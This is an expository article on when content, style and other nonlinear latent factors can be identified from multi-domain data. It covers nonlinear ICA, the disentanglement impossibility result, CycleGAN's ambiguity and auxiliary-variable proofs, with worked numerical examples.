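# When content, style and other nonlinear latent factors can be identified from multi-domain data, and what this means for interpreting learned representations

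## Content, style and what it means to recover them

Many statistical models treat data such as images, sound recordings or measurements of gene activity as the output of a smaller number of hidden quantities, called latent factors. A photograph of a face holds millions of pixel values, yet a few dozen factors, such as the shape of the head, the direction of the light and the expression, may account for most of the differences between such photographs. Representation learning, a branch of machine learning, tries to compute these factors from the data, usually with a neural network. Since nobody observes the factors directly, the data may not determine them. Identifiability theory concerns when they do. The problem first arose decades ago in factor analysis, where the factors combine linearly. Current work mostly deals with data that are an unknown nonlinear function of the factors.

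*Content-Style Identification via Differential Independence* (Timilsina, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with handwritten digits in two colour schemes. One dataset shows white digits on an orange background, the other green digits on black. Each dataset is a domain, a collection of samples with a known label (here the colour scheme). If the same digits appear in both domains in the same proportions, digit identity is part of what the field calls content. The colours differ between the domains and make up the style. The two datasets are unpaired, meaning that no record links a particular white 3 to a particular green 3. A method for separating the digits from their colours can therefore use only the images and the two domain labels.

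### The generating model

The model behind the example is x = g(c, s), where x is an image, c and s are lists of numbers that describe its content and style, and g is the mixing function, the unknown process that turns these factors into pixels. Content c follows the same distribution p(c) in every domain. Style s follows a distribution pₙ(s) that depends on the domain n, so its colors range over shades of orange and white in one domain and over blacks and greens in the other.

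The mixing function has no index n, so the same process generates images in both domains, and any difference between the domains must come from s. Shrestha and Fu (2024) list this as a limitation of their work in *Content-Style Learning from Unaligned Domains*, because it suits images of one resolution but does not cover domains as different as text and audio. The digit example is also slightly loose, because digit identity takes ten values, while most of the theorems need continuous factors. It is safer to think of c as a continuous description of the digit's shape, with the 3s in one region of its range and the 7s in another.

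Theorists nearly always assume that g is invertible, which means that two different settings of the factors never produce the same image. If the style could make both the digit and the background white, a white 3 and a white 7 would be the same blank picture, and no method could tell which digit it contained. An object completely hidden behind another breaks the assumption in the same way. Invertibility is only needed on images that g can produce. A colour image of 28 by 28 pixels has 2,352 numbers, and most settings of those numbers look like static. The images of digits occupy a thin curved surface in the space of all such images, and as Shrestha and Fu explain, g can match points on this surface one to one with settings of the factors even when there are far more pixels than factors.

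The other standard assumption is that the image is a smooth (differentiable) function of the factors, so a small change in the factors makes a small change in the image. Yao, Rancati and colleagues (2024) also require a smooth inverse in *Unifying Causal Representation Learning with the Invariance Principle*. These assumptions don't account for the noise in real images. Yao and colleagues say that when the noise is added to the image and is independent of the factors, a standard deconvolution step reduces the noisy case to the noiseless one.

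Smoothness matters because it gives the theory its main tool, the Jacobian. The Jacobian of g is a table with one row for each pixel value and one column for each factor. Each entry is the rate at which that pixel value changes as that factor changes, with all other factors held fixed. In the digits example, the column for background hue has zeros at pixels inside the stroke and non-zero entries at background pixels. The columns for the content factors form one block and the columns for the style factors form another, and several of the conditions for recovery concern these two blocks.

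### Identifiability

Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, give the standard definition. A model with parameters θ is identifiable if different values of θ always produce different distributions of observations. They illustrate it with coins. If θ is the probability of heads, the model is identifiable, because the share of heads equals θ in the limit of infinitely many tosses. Suppose instead that a computer program draws a number z from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and prints only whether the result is "heads", which happens when z is at least zero. The probability of heads then depends only on the ratio μ/σ. A mean of 1 with a standard deviation of 2 gives heads about 69% of the time, and so does a mean of 2 with a standard deviation of 4, so no number of tosses can distinguish the two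 programs. The distribution of tosses does determine the ratio, so the parameters are determined up to a common rescaling. In nearly all results about latent factors, the data likewise determine the factors up to some stated ambiguity.

In the content-style model, a candidate consists of a mixing function, a content distribution and a style distribution for each domain. The factors are identifiable if they are the same, up to the stated ambiguity, in every candidate that satisfies the assumptions and exactly reproduces the distribution of images in every domain. The process that really produced the images is one of these candidates if it satisfies the assumptions, so candidates that agree with one another also agree with the truth. If the real process violates the assumptions, fitted models might still agree with one another, but this would not show that they had recovered the true factors.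 *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) uses "statistical identifiability" for agreement between separately trained models and "structural identifiability" for agreement with the hidden quantities behind the data.

Nelson and colleagues define identifiability over all parameter settings that minimise the average loss on the true data distribution, which amounts to assuming infinite data and perfect optimisation. A real network is trained on a finite sample, and training may stop far from a minimum. It can therefore learn the wrong factors in two ways. It may fit poorly although the factors are identifiable, in which case more data or better training can help. Or it may reproduce the images perfectly although the factors are not identifiable, as in the simulated coin example. Without further assumptions, factors are normally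 not identifiable when the mixing function is nonlinear. Nelson and colleagues also give a weaker definition, in which representations need only agree to within a tolerance ε. This is probably closer to what one can hope for in practice.

### How much of the factors comes back

Let f be a trained encoder, a function that maps an image to learned factors. An image is x = g(z), where z stands for all the true factors together. The combined function h(z) = f(g(z)) maps the true factors directly to the learned ones. If f and g are smooth and invertible, so is h. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026) defines each level of recovery by the class of functions to which h must belong.

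Four possible versions of h for two factors show the difference. The middle columns give the learned numbers when the true factors are (3, 2) and when they are (3, 1).

| Learned factors | From (3, 2) | From (3, 1) | Level of recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2·z₂, −z₁) | (4, −3) | (2, −3) | up to order and scale |
| (z₂³, 2·z₁) | (8, 6) | (1, 6) | component-wise |
| (z₁ + z₂, z₁ − z₂) | (5, 1) | (4, 2) | up to a linear map |
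| (z₁ + z₂³, z₂) | (11, 2) | (4, 1) | only as a block of two |

In the first two rows, one learned number changes and the other doesn't. This is component-wise recovery, in which each learned number is an invertible function of exactly one true factor, and only the order and units are unknown. (The inverse of cubing isn't smooth at zero, but this doesn't affect the illustration.) In the third row, both numbers change. No information is lost, since half the sum of the learned numbers is z₁ and half their difference is z₂, but neither number is itself a factor. The mixture in the fourth row is also invertible, but its inverse is nonlinear.

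The Jacobian of h shows the same distinctions. For the pair (z₂³, 2·z₁), its rows are (0, 3z₂²) and (2, 0), with a single non-zero entry in each row and column. For the sum and difference, its rows are (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are constant and contain no zeros. The main step in proving component-wise recovery is usually to show that certain entries of the Jacobian must be zero.

Block-wise recovery is informative only when there are at least two groups of factors, because any invertible encoder recovers the set of all factors as one block. Suppose there are two content factors, c₁ and c₂, and one style factor, s, and the learned numbers are (c₁ + c₂, c₂³, 2s). The first two numbers mix c₁ with c₂ but depend only on content, and the third depends only on style. *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues, 2021)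 introduced this notion for content. Its definition requires the learned content to be an invertible function of the true content, so that it contains "all and only information" about it. The word "only" excludes cases like (c₁ + s, c₂, s), where the learned numbers still determine all three factors but style has leaked into the content block. Content can also leak into the style block, as in (c₁, c₂, s + c₁), where the encoder has recovered content as a block but not style.

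Only some of these levels can be ranked by strength. Component-wise recovery implies block-wise recovery, as Yao and colleagues note, and the two coincide when every factor forms its own block. Recovery up to a linear map of all the factors neither implies recovery of content as a block nor follows from it. Papers also use "affine" in different senses. Yao and colleagues use "affine-identifiability" for recovery up to reordering, rescaling and shifting of single factors, while Joshi and colleagues use "affine" for the far weaker case where any invertible matrix may mix the factors.

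### Which level is enough for which purpose

One practical use of content and style is translation between domains, such as redrawing a white 3 on orange in the colours of a particular green digit on black. Shrestha and Fu describe doing this by encoding both images, then passing the source's content and the target's style through the learned generator.

Block-wise recovery of content and style is enough for translation, which combines the source image's content with the target image's style. Suppose content and style are one number each, with content 3 and style 1 in the source image and content 7 and style 4 in the target image. The correct translation has content 3 and style 4. If the encoder cubes content and doubles style, the source becomes (27, 2), the target becomes (343, 8), and the combination is (27, 8). The learned generator fits the data exactly, so it undoes the encoder's distortions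 and produces the image with content 3 and style 4. Any other invertible distortion of each block would cancel in the same way, including one that mixes many content factors with one another.

Combining the source's content with the target's style fails if content leaks into the learned style number. If the encoder outputs content correctly but outputs style plus content where it should output style alone, the source becomes (3, 4) and the target (7, 11). The combination (3, 11) then decodes to content 3 and style 8, which is the right digit in the wrong colour. Recovery up to a linear map is no better for this purpose. If the learned numbers are the sum and difference of content and style, the source is (4, 2), the target is (11, 3), and the combination (4, 3) decodes to content 3.5 and style 0.5, so the digit changes as well. Linear recovery does let anyone who has labels for a factor compute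 that factor from the learned numbers with a linear formula.

Recovering content as a block is not enough to say what a single coordinate means. Suppose the content of a digit consists of its slant and the thickness of its stroke. An encoder that recovers content as a block may output slant plus thickness as its first number and slant minus thickness as its second. Translation would work perfectly, but a researcher who labelled the first number "slant" would be wrong, because increasing it would also thicken the stroke. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) describes block-wise recovery as identifying modules rather than individual variables. Only component-wise recovery justifies interpreting a single coordinate, and even then, equal steps in the coordinate need not be equal steps in slant. The sign is also arbitrary. Nelson and colleagues give the example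 of a learned horizontal position, which could run from left to right or from right to left with no reason to prefer either.

### Independence and the two usual scores

Two factors are independent if knowing the value of one leaves the probabilities for the other unchanged. Independence is a stronger condition than zero correlation. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a normally distributed factor with mean zero and a second factor equal to its square plus some noise. Their correlation is zero, even though the second depends on the first.

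Factors are conditionally independent given the domain if they are independent within each domain. For example, the exact shades of the background and the digit may be independent within the orange domain and within the black domain. Pooling the two datasets would still make the shades strongly dependent, because an orange background always comes with a white digit. Some theorems require every factor to be independent of every other within a domain. Others require only block independence, which means that content as a whole is independent of style as a whole, though slant and thickness may still depend on each other. Even block independence can fail. In one experiment, Timilsina and colleagues deliberately made content and style dependent by building a version of the digits in which the colours depend on which digit is shown.

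To test a method, researchers mostly use artificial data, where they know the true factors and can compare them with the learned ones. The mean correlation coefficient, or MCC, checks for component-wise recovery. Researchers compute the absolute correlation between every learned number and every true factor, match them one to one to maximize the total, and average over the pairs. Joshi and colleagues found MCC in 25 of 62 conference papers on the subject, more than any other score. The alternative, R², is the share of the variance in the true factors that a regression on the learned numbers accounts for. A linear regression tests for recovery up to a linear map, and a flexible nonlinear regression tests whether the learned numbers contain a whole block of factors.

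The pairs from the table show how the scores differ when the two factors are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1. For the sum and difference, every learned number has an absolute correlation of 0.71 with every factor, so the MCC is 0.71, while linear R² is 1. For (z₂³, 2·z₁), the ordinary correlation between z₂ and its cube is only 0.77, which lowers the MCC to 0.89 even though each learned number depends on only one factor. A version of MCC that compares ranks instead of values gives 1. A score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which level of recovery it measures, and both scores have further weaknesses when samples are small or factors are correlated.

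### Content in this sense and in the ordinary one

In the model, content is whatever has the same distribution in every domain. This often differs from the everyday meaning of a picture's content, which is what the picture shows. Timilsina and colleagues also work with photographs of animal faces in three domains: cats, dogs and wild animals. Poses are shared across the three, so pose is content. Breed is style, even though most people would name it first if asked what the picture shows.

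Whether a factor counts as content or style also depends on the datasets. If 7s made up a tenth of the orange images and a third of the black ones, digit identity would have a different distribution in each domain and would count as style. Stroke thickness would remain content as long as its distribution was the same in both, even though it wouldn't normally be called the subject of the picture. If digit identity also had the same distribution in both, adding a third domain that contained only the digits 0 to 4 would change it from content to style.

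Von Kügelgen and colleagues measured a closely related effect by training networks on pairs of altered copies of the same image, where content means whatever the alteration leaves unchanged. The images were computer renderings of seven kinds of object, including a teapot, a hare and a dragon. When the alteration was a small crop, the learned content predicted the background hue with an R² of 1.00, but a classifier for the kind of object had an accuracy of only 0.14, about chance for seven classes. Presumably a small crop often misses the object but nearly always includes some background. When the researchers also distorted the colours, the classifier's accuracy rose to 1.00 and the R² for background hue fell to 0.02. The images were the same in both runs, so the choice of alteration determined which of their properties the network learned as content.

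## Why matching the data does not fix the factors

If the mixing function is linear and the factors are independent, the data distribution usually determines the factors up to order and scale. Independence is not enough to determine them if the mixing function can be any smooth invertible function.

### The linear case

Independent component analysis (ICA) recovers independent factors from mixtures of them. Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?*, illustrate it with a party where several people talk at once and several microphones record them. In the linear version, each recording is a weighted sum of the voices, x = As, where A is an unknown matrix of weights. The data cannot determine the scale or order of the factors, because doubling a factor and halving its weights leaves the data unchanged, and so does renumbering the factors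 (Forré, 2026, *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis*). Apart from scale and order, the data determine the factors if at most one of them has a normal (Gaussian) distribution.

Normal factors are an exception because of their symmetry. The joint density of two independent standard normal factors depends only on the distance from the origin, so their values form a round cloud. Rotating the cloud by any angle leaves it unchanged, so the new coordinates are still independent. Two independent factors that are uniform between −1 and 1 fill a square. Rotating the square by 45 degrees gives a diamond, whose coordinates are dependent. At the right-hand corner the second coordinate must be 0, but when the first coordinate is 0, the second can be anything from −1.41 to 1.41.

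Hyvärinen and colleagues give a short proof for factors with smooth densities. For two factors it comes down to one equation. Rescaling the data to make the coordinates uncorrelated, with variance 1, leaves only an unknown rotation by an angle θ between the true factors and any candidate factors (apart from a possible change of sign). If the candidates are independent, the logarithm of their joint density is a function of one plus a function of the other, so its mixed second derivative is zero. In terms of the true factors s₁ and s₂, with densities p₁ and p₂, this means that

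cos θ · sin θ · [(log p₁)″(s₁) − (log p₂)″(s₂)] = 0 for all s₁ and s₂.

Either θ is a multiple of 90 degrees, which only swaps the factors or changes their signs, or the bracket is zero everywhere. Since s₁ and s₂ vary separately, the bracket can be zero everywhere only if both second derivatives equal the same constant. Only a normal density has a logarithm with a constant second derivative, so both factors would have to be normal. Theorems by Darmois and Skitovich from the 1950s extend this result to densities that are not smooth, such as the uniform density.

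### Independent factors from any data

Independence is a much weaker constraint when the mixing function can be nonlinear. Darmois showed this in 1952 with a construction that turns any continuous data into independent factors. Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1999) generalised it in *Nonlinear independent component analysis*. For two observed numbers x₁ and x₂, the construction works as follows.

1. Replace x₁ by u₁ = P(X₁ ≤ x₁), the share of the data whose first number is at most x₁. Like any percentile rank, u₁ is uniform between 0 and 1.
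2. Replace x₂ by u₂ = P(X₂ ≤ x₂ | X₁ = x₁), its rank among only those data points that have the same first number. This rank is uniform whatever the value of x₁, so u₂ is independent of u₁.
3. If there are more observed numbers, rank each one among the data points that agree on all the earlier numbers.
4. Reverse these steps to get a function from (u₁, u₂) back to (x₁, x₂). With this as the mixing function and independent uniform factors, the model reproduces the data distribution exactly.

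Suppose the true factors s₁ and s₂ are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and the data are x₁ = s₁ and x₂ = s₁ + s₂. The factors (0.2, 0.6) then produce the data point (0.2, 0.8). If the construction starts with x₁, it returns (0.2, 0.6), which happen to be the true factors. If it starts with x₂, the first new factor is the share of the data with x₂ at most 0.8, which is 0.8²/2 = 0.32. Among the points with x₂ = 0.8, x₁ is uniform between 0 and 0.8, so 0.2 has rank 0.25 and the new factors are (0.32, 0.25).

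These factors are also independent and uniform, but they mix the true ones. When s₁ + s₂ is below 1, they equal (s₁ + s₂)²/2 and s₁/(s₁ + s₂). The formula changes at 1, which puts a kink in the mixing function. The sharp edges of the uniform distribution cause this kink, and smooth densities avoid it. Linear ICA would recover s₁ and s₂ from the same data because neither is normal. The second solution exists only because the model now allows nonlinear functions.

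Gresele and colleagues point out that the construction gives independent factors even when the true factors depend on each other, so finding independent factors is no evidence that the true ones are independent. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) notes the absurd consequence that any observed variable could count as an independent factor. At the party, the raw recording from the first microphone would count as a separated voice. Knowing the distribution of each true factor does not help either, because a further rescaling can give the new factors those same distributions.

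The construction assumes that the samples are independent draws from a single distribution. Later results avoid the construction by using either the order of samples in time or several domains in which the factors have different distributions.

### Rotating the factors

Another argument starts from a correct model with mixing function g and two true factors, which we suppose are independent standard normals. Rotating the factors by 45 degrees turns (1, 0) into (0.71, 0.71). Define a new mixing function that rotates its input back by 45 degrees and then applies g, so that it maps (0.71, 0.71) to the same image that g produces from (1, 0). The rotated factors are also independent standard normals, so the new model produces every image with the same probability as the old one.

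In the linear case, non-normal factors prevented this. In the nonlinear case they don't, because a nonlinear function can make them normal first. If the true factors are uniform between 0 and 1, the steps for the point (0.84, 0.50) are:

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| True factors | (0.84, 0.50) |
| Convert each to the normal value with the same rank | (1, 0) |
| Rotate by 45 degrees | (0.71, 0.71) |
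| Convert each back to its rank | (0.76, 0.76) |

The new factors are independent and uniform, like the old ones. If only the second true factor changes, from 0.50 to 0.84, the normal values become (1, 1), the rotation gives (0, 1.41), and the new factors are (0.50, 0.92). Both new factors have changed, so the model has not recovered the true factors component-wise.

For factors with any smooth densities, the whole map is F⁻¹ ∘ Φ ∘ R ∘ Φ⁻¹ ∘ F, read from right to left. Here F replaces each factor by its rank, Φ does the same for a standard normal variable, and R is the rotation. This map is measure-preserving, meaning that it is invertible and moves points without changing their distribution. Each rotation angle gives a different map, so infinitely many models fit the data equally well. *The Incomplete Rosetta Stone Problem* (2019) notes that applying any measure-preserving map of the unit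 cube to the output of the ranking construction gives another set of independent factors.

*Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2022) describes Darmois's construction and measure-preserving maps as two general ways to build spurious solutions. Restricting the mixing function can exclude these solutions. Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed earlier that for two factors the solution is unique up to a rotation if the mixing function preserves angles and some other assumptions hold.

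### The impossibility theorem and the experiment of 2018

By the late 2010s, many machine learning researchers were trying to learn separate factors from unlabelled images, a goal they called disentanglement. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) applied the rotation argument to this work in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. They proved that for two or more independent factors, infinitely many invertible maps preserve the factors' joint distribution while making every new factor depend on every old one. To construct such maps, they convert the factors to normal variables, multiply them by an orthogonal matrix without zero entries, and convert them back. A learned representation that separates the factors of one model therefore mixes those of another model that fits the images equally well.

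The theorem concerns arbitrary generating models, but Locatello and colleagues noted that real data might have structure that a method could exploit. So they also tested how well six existing methods worked in practice. All six were variants of the variational autoencoder, in which one network encodes an image as a few numbers and another reconstructs the image from them. The variants add different penalties intended to separate the factors, in most cases by making the numbers independent.

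The researchers trained each variant on seven datasets, at six penalty strengths and with 50 random seeds, for a total of 12,600 models, all with the same network architecture. (A seed sets the random choices in training, such as the initial weights.) The datasets contained simple images with known factors, such as an object's position and shape. Six scores measured how well each model had separated the factors.

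The choice of method explained only 37% of the variance in the scores, averaged over the tests. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the remaining 41% came from the seed. A run with a poor setting and a good seed often beat one with a good setting and a poor seed. The seed can also change how well training optimises the model, so the 41% does not measure the effect of non-identifiability alone.

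Choosing a good model without labels was also difficult, because quantities that need no labels, such as the reconstruction error, had no consistent relation to the scores. The researchers also tried using labels to find the best setting on one dataset and then reusing it. With a new seed but the same dataset and score, the chosen setting did at least as well as a randomly selected model in 80.7% of trials. This fell to 59.3% on a different dataset, and to 54.9%, little better than chance, when both the dataset and the score changed.

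The penalties also did not always have the intended effect on the representation. The encoder gives a mean and a variance for each number in the representation. Training uses random samples drawn around the mean, while researchers normally use the means themselves as the representation. Stronger penalties generally made the samples less correlated, but for all except one method they made the means more correlated. An extended version of the study, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), adds that the scores do not always agree on which models count as disentangled.

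These results come from testing the methods of 2018 on small artificial datasets, and they don't show that every unsupervised method must fail. Locatello and colleagues recommended that researchers state their assumptions and use further information, such as groups of related images or the order of frames in a video, and much of the later theory does so.

### Translation between unpaired domains

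Measure-preserving maps cause a similar problem in translation between two unpaired domains. CycleGAN, a widely used method, trains one network, G, to translate from the first domain to the second and another, F, to translate back. Two discriminator networks compare translated images with real ones, which pushes each translator to match the distribution of its target domain. A cycle-consistency penalty also pushes G and F to recover the original image after translating it to the other domain and back.

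Suppose 3s are as common as 7s among handwritten digits, and also among printed ones. A translator could turn every handwritten 7 into a printed 3 and every handwritten 3 into a printed 7. The output would have the right proportion of each digit, and every image would look like a printed digit. Cycle consistency would not reveal the error, because the reverse translator could swap the digits back.

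Moriakov, Adler and Teuwen (2020), in *Kernel of CycleGAN as a Principle homogeneous space*, prove this in general. Let φ be any measure-preserving map of the first domain other than the identity. If G and F have zero loss, then so does the pair that applies φ before G and the inverse of φ after F. Applying φ doesn't change the distribution of G's inputs, so the distribution of its outputs stays the same, and φ and its inverse cancel in a round trip. They also prove the converse, that any two perfect solutions differ by exactly one such map, so there are as many perfect solutions as measure-preserving maps.

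*Towards Identifiable Unsupervised Domain Translation* (Shrestha and Fu, 2024) shows that nearly every distribution has maps that change individual values but leave the distribution the same. A continuous map of this kind exists for any continuous, positive density on a region without holes, and one such map is enough to make the translation ambiguous. For a normal distribution with mean μ, an example is h(x) = 2μ − x. If the slant of digits is normally distributed around 10 degrees, this map changes a slant of 25 degrees to −5 degrees without changing the overall distribution of slants.

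A common remedy is an identity penalty, which discourages the translators from changing images more than necessary, but Moriakov and colleagues show that its effect is limited. Adding φ to a solution increases the penalty by its weight times an amount that depends on how far φ moves the images on average. For very different domains, such as two kinds of medical scan, a correct translation must change the image a great deal, so the weight has to be small and the penalty does little to distinguish a correct solution from a wrong one. Moriakov and colleagues also found that CycleGAN could learn one of these unwanted maps when translating a domain to itself, where the correct answer is to change nothing.

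### Matching within subgroups

Shrestha and Fu propose dividing both domains into corresponding subgroups and requiring the same translator to match the distributions in each subgroup. For faces, the subgroups could be people with black hair and people with other hair colours. The method requires a subgroup label for each training image, but no paired images.

This helps because a map that preserves one subgroup's distribution will often change another's. Reflecting slants about 10 degrees preserves a normal distribution with mean 10 but turns one with mean 20 into one with mean 0. The formal "sufficiently diverse condition" requires that any two separate connected regions of the image space have different probabilities in at least one subgroup. The proof idea is that if a continuous map preserved every subgroup's distribution but moved some point, it would also move a small region around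 that point to a separate region. The two regions would then have equal probability in every subgroup, which the condition rules out.

Two normal distributions with equal variance and different means satisfy the condition when the data are a single number. The ratio of their densities rises steadily along the line, so two separate intervals cannot be equally likely under both. In two dimensions, such a pair no longer satisfies the condition. Suppose two subgroups of digits differ in average slant but have the same normal distribution of stroke thickness, independent of slant. Reflecting thickness about its mean preserves both subgroups' distributions, so a translator that swaps thick and thin strokes would still match the data.

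Shrestha and Fu prove that the probability of correct recovery is at least 1 − ρ^k, where k is the number of pairs of subgroups and ρ bounds the probability that a pair fails the condition. With ρ = 0.5, two subgroups give at least 50%, while four subgroups form six pairs and give at least 98%. But multiplying the probabilities treats the failures as independent. If the subgroups don't differ in thickness, every pair fails, however many there are. A second theorem shows that the translation error stays small if the condition fails only on small regions. It doesn't help here because the two equally likely regions, thick digits and thin digits, each contain half of all digits.

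In their experiments, the method had the lowest translation errors of all the methods tested. One task was to translate handwritten digits into digits rotated by 90 degrees, with the ten digit labels as subgroups. Measured by perceptual distance from the correct image, the method scored 0.11, against 0.27 for CycleGAN and 0.25 for the best alternatives. None of the alternatives on this task had the labels, which directly prevent a 7 from becoming a 3. The comparison was fairer on a second task, translating outlines of shoes into rotated photographs with four types of shoe as subgroups, because one competitor had the same labels. The method scored 0.29 there, and that competitor scored 0.38.

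The method uses discriminators, whose training can be unstable. A follow-up paper, *Diversified Flow Matching with Translation Identifiability* (Shrestha and Fu, 2025), replaces them with a network that moves points gradually from one distribution to the other. Shrestha and Fu tested it on artificial data with two subgroups, each a round, normally distributed cloud of points, where the correct translation takes each point x to −x. Simpler versions sent points to the wrong cloud, with average errors of about 10. The new method matched both clouds closely, but its average error was 2.42 in two dimensions and 3.20 in three.

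The remaining errors are about as large as they would be if each cloud were slid into place without being turned round. Each point would miss its target by twice its distance from the centre of its cloud, an average miss of 2.51 in two dimensions and 3.19 in three. The subgroups therefore seem to have determined which cloud a point lands in, but not its position within that cloud.

The same limit applies to faces. When Shrestha and Fu translated photographs into cartoon faces with only "male" and "female" as subgroups, the labels ruled out turning a man into a woman, but matching the two distributions could still pair a man with the wrong male cartoon. The new method scored 0.59 on perceptual distance from the original photograph, against 0.58 for the version with discriminators and 0.66 for the gradual method without labels. Both papers assume that each image has exactly one correct translation.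 If the style can vary, a model can transform the content differently for each style, which adds further ambiguity.

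## Recovering each changing factor from many domains

A measure-preserving map that mixes the factors but keeps them independent in one domain will usually make them dependent in a second domain where they have a different distribution. A model that requires independence in both domains then rules out that map. In their 2023 review, Hyvärinen and colleagues explain that each additional domain adds independence constraints while the mixing function stays the same. With enough domains that differ in the right way, the data determine every changing factor component-wise.

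The theorems treat the domain label as an example of an auxiliary variable, an observed quantity u that accompanies each data point and affects the distribution of the factors. The factors must be conditionally independent given u. Forré describes auxiliary variables as the dominant way to make nonlinear ICA identifiable. The main alternative, which *Diverse Influence Component Analysis* (2025) reviews, is to restrict the mixing function.

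### From time segments to auxiliary variables

In an early method, described in *Unsupervised Feature Extraction by Time-Contrastive Learning and Nonlinear ICA*, Hyvärinen and Morioka (2016) create domains by dividing a time series into segments. They train a network to predict which segment each data point came from. The network's last hidden layer computes a list of features, and the score for each segment is a weighted sum of these features plus a constant. After training, they keep the features and discard the rest of the classifier.

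With unlimited data and segments of equal length, the best possible score for a segment, relative to the first segment, is the data point's log density in that segment minus its log density in the first. In the ICA model, the log density of a data point is the sum of the log densities of its factors plus a Jacobian log-determinant, which measures how much the mixing function stretches or compresses space around that point. The mixing function is the same in every segment, so the log-determinant cancels in the subtraction, leaving only functions of the factors.

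Suppose the factors are normal with mean zero, and their variances change from segment to segment. The log density of a factor s with variance σ² is −s²/(2σ²) plus a constant, so the difference in log density between two segments is a weighted sum of the squared factors plus a constant. The same difference is also a weighted sum of the features plus a constant. If there are at least n + 1 segments for n factors, and the variances change in sufficiently different ways, these equations can be solved for the squared factors as a linear function of the features. If the factors are also independent in the pooled data, linear ICA can then separate the squares, because they are not normal. Squaring loses each factor's sign. Hyvärinen and Morioka prove that the data also determine the signs, up to one overall flip per factor, but they say the procedure in their proof may be very difficult to carry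 out.

The method recovered 20 artificial factors reasonably well from nonlinear mixtures, while the three alternatives failed. The results improved with more segments and worsened with more layers in the mixing network. The method was also trained on magnetic recordings of brain activity from nine resting volunteers. The features it learned helped a simple classifier distinguish periods of sound, images, touch and rest in other recordings better than the features of competing methods did. Nobody knows the true factors behind brain activity, so this test shows that the features are useful but not that they are the true factors.

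In *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning*, Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner (2018) replaced the segment number with a general auxiliary variable u. It could be the time, the previous observation, a class label, the text that accompanies an image, or the identity of the patient in a medical study. Their network receives pairs of an observation x and a value of u, some genuine and some with u shuffled, and learns to distinguish the two. Its score is a sum of n terms, each depending on u and only one learned factor, so it has the same form as the log density of independent factors.

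Computing u from x itself often fails because the factors are dependent given u. For example, if u is the sum of two factors, the first factor determines the second once u is fixed. *Self-sufficient Independent Component Analysis for Demixing Flows* (2025) presents a later variant in which each factor has its own auxiliary variable.

### Why the proof needs 2n + 1 domains

Time-contrastive learning assumes a particular form for the factors' densities. Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner prove component-wise recovery for a much wider range of smooth densities, given 2n + 1 domains for n factors. The number comes from counting the unknowns in a system of linear equations.

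Suppose the true model and a learned model both reproduce the data exactly in every domain. Let z be the true factors and ẑ the learned ones, with z = v(ẑ) for some smooth invertible function v. Let qᵢ(zᵢ, u) be the log density of the true factor zᵢ in domain u, and let q̂ₖ(ẑₖ, u) be the log density of the learned factor ẑₖ in that domain. The aim is to show that each true factor depends on only one learned factor.

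1. **Write the log density as a sum.** The factors are independent within each domain, so the log density of all the true factors together is the sum of the qᵢ. The same holds for the learned factors and the q̂ₖ.
2. **Change variables.** Both models give the same distribution of data, so their log densities differ only by the stretching term of v. With J for the Jacobian of v, this means that
 Σₖ q̂ₖ(ẑₖ, u) = Σᵢ qᵢ(zᵢ, u) + log |det J(ẑ)|.
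3. **Differentiate with respect to two different learned factors, ẑₐ and ẑ_b.** The left side becomes zero, because each of its terms depends on only one learned factor. The right side gives
 0 = Σᵢ [qᵢ″(zᵢ, u)·Aᵢ + qᵢ′(zᵢ, u)·Bᵢ] + D.
 Here Aᵢ is the product of the derivatives of zᵢ with respect to ẑₐ and ẑ_b, Bᵢ is the mixed second derivative of zᵢ, and D comes from the determinant.
4. **Subtract a reference domain.** The function v is the same in every domain, so Aᵢ, Bᵢ and D are too. Subtracting the equation for a reference domain u₀ removes D:
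 0 = Σᵢ [Δqᵢ″·Aᵢ + Δqᵢ′·Bᵢ],
 where Δ stands for the difference from the reference domain.
5. **Solve the system.** At any given point there are 2n unknowns, A₁ to Aₙ and B₁ to Bₙ. Each domain apart from the reference supplies one equation. If 2n such domains supply linearly independent equations, the only solution is that every Aᵢ and every Bᵢ is zero.

Since Aᵢ is zero and is a product of two derivatives, at least one of the derivatives must be zero. This holds for every pair of learned factors, so zᵢ depends on at most one of them. The Jacobian of v is invertible, so each true factor depends on exactly one learned factor, and no two depend on the same one. The pairing cannot change from point to point, because the Jacobian is continuous and would not be invertible where the pairing switched.

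The assumption of variability is that the equations are linearly independent. For example, two normally distributed factors could both have mean 0 and variance 1 in the reference domain, while each of the other four domains changes the mean or variance of one factor.

| Domain | Change from the reference domain | Resulting equation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | mean of z₁ is 1 | B₁ = 0 |
| 2 | mean of z₂ is 1 | B₂ = 0 |
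| 3 | variance of z₁ is 1/2 | A₁ + z₁·B₁ = 0 |
| 4 | variance of z₂ is 1/2 | A₂ + z₂·B₂ = 0 |

The first two equations make B₁ and B₂ zero, and the last two then make A₁ and A₂ zero, so these five domains are enough. If domain 4 had instead changed the variance of z₁ to 1/3, five domains would have been too few, because domain 4's equation would have been twice domain 3's and A₂ would have been undetermined.

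### When only the means change

Domains 1 and 2 change only the means, and their equations contain no A because the second derivative of the log density of a normal factor with variance 1 is −1 whatever the mean. Domains like these can show that the Bs are zero, but cannot show whether the As are. For example, a rotation by 45 degrees satisfies their equations because it is linear and its second derivatives are zero, but its A₁ and A₂ are 0.5 and −0.5 (or the reverse, depending on the direction).

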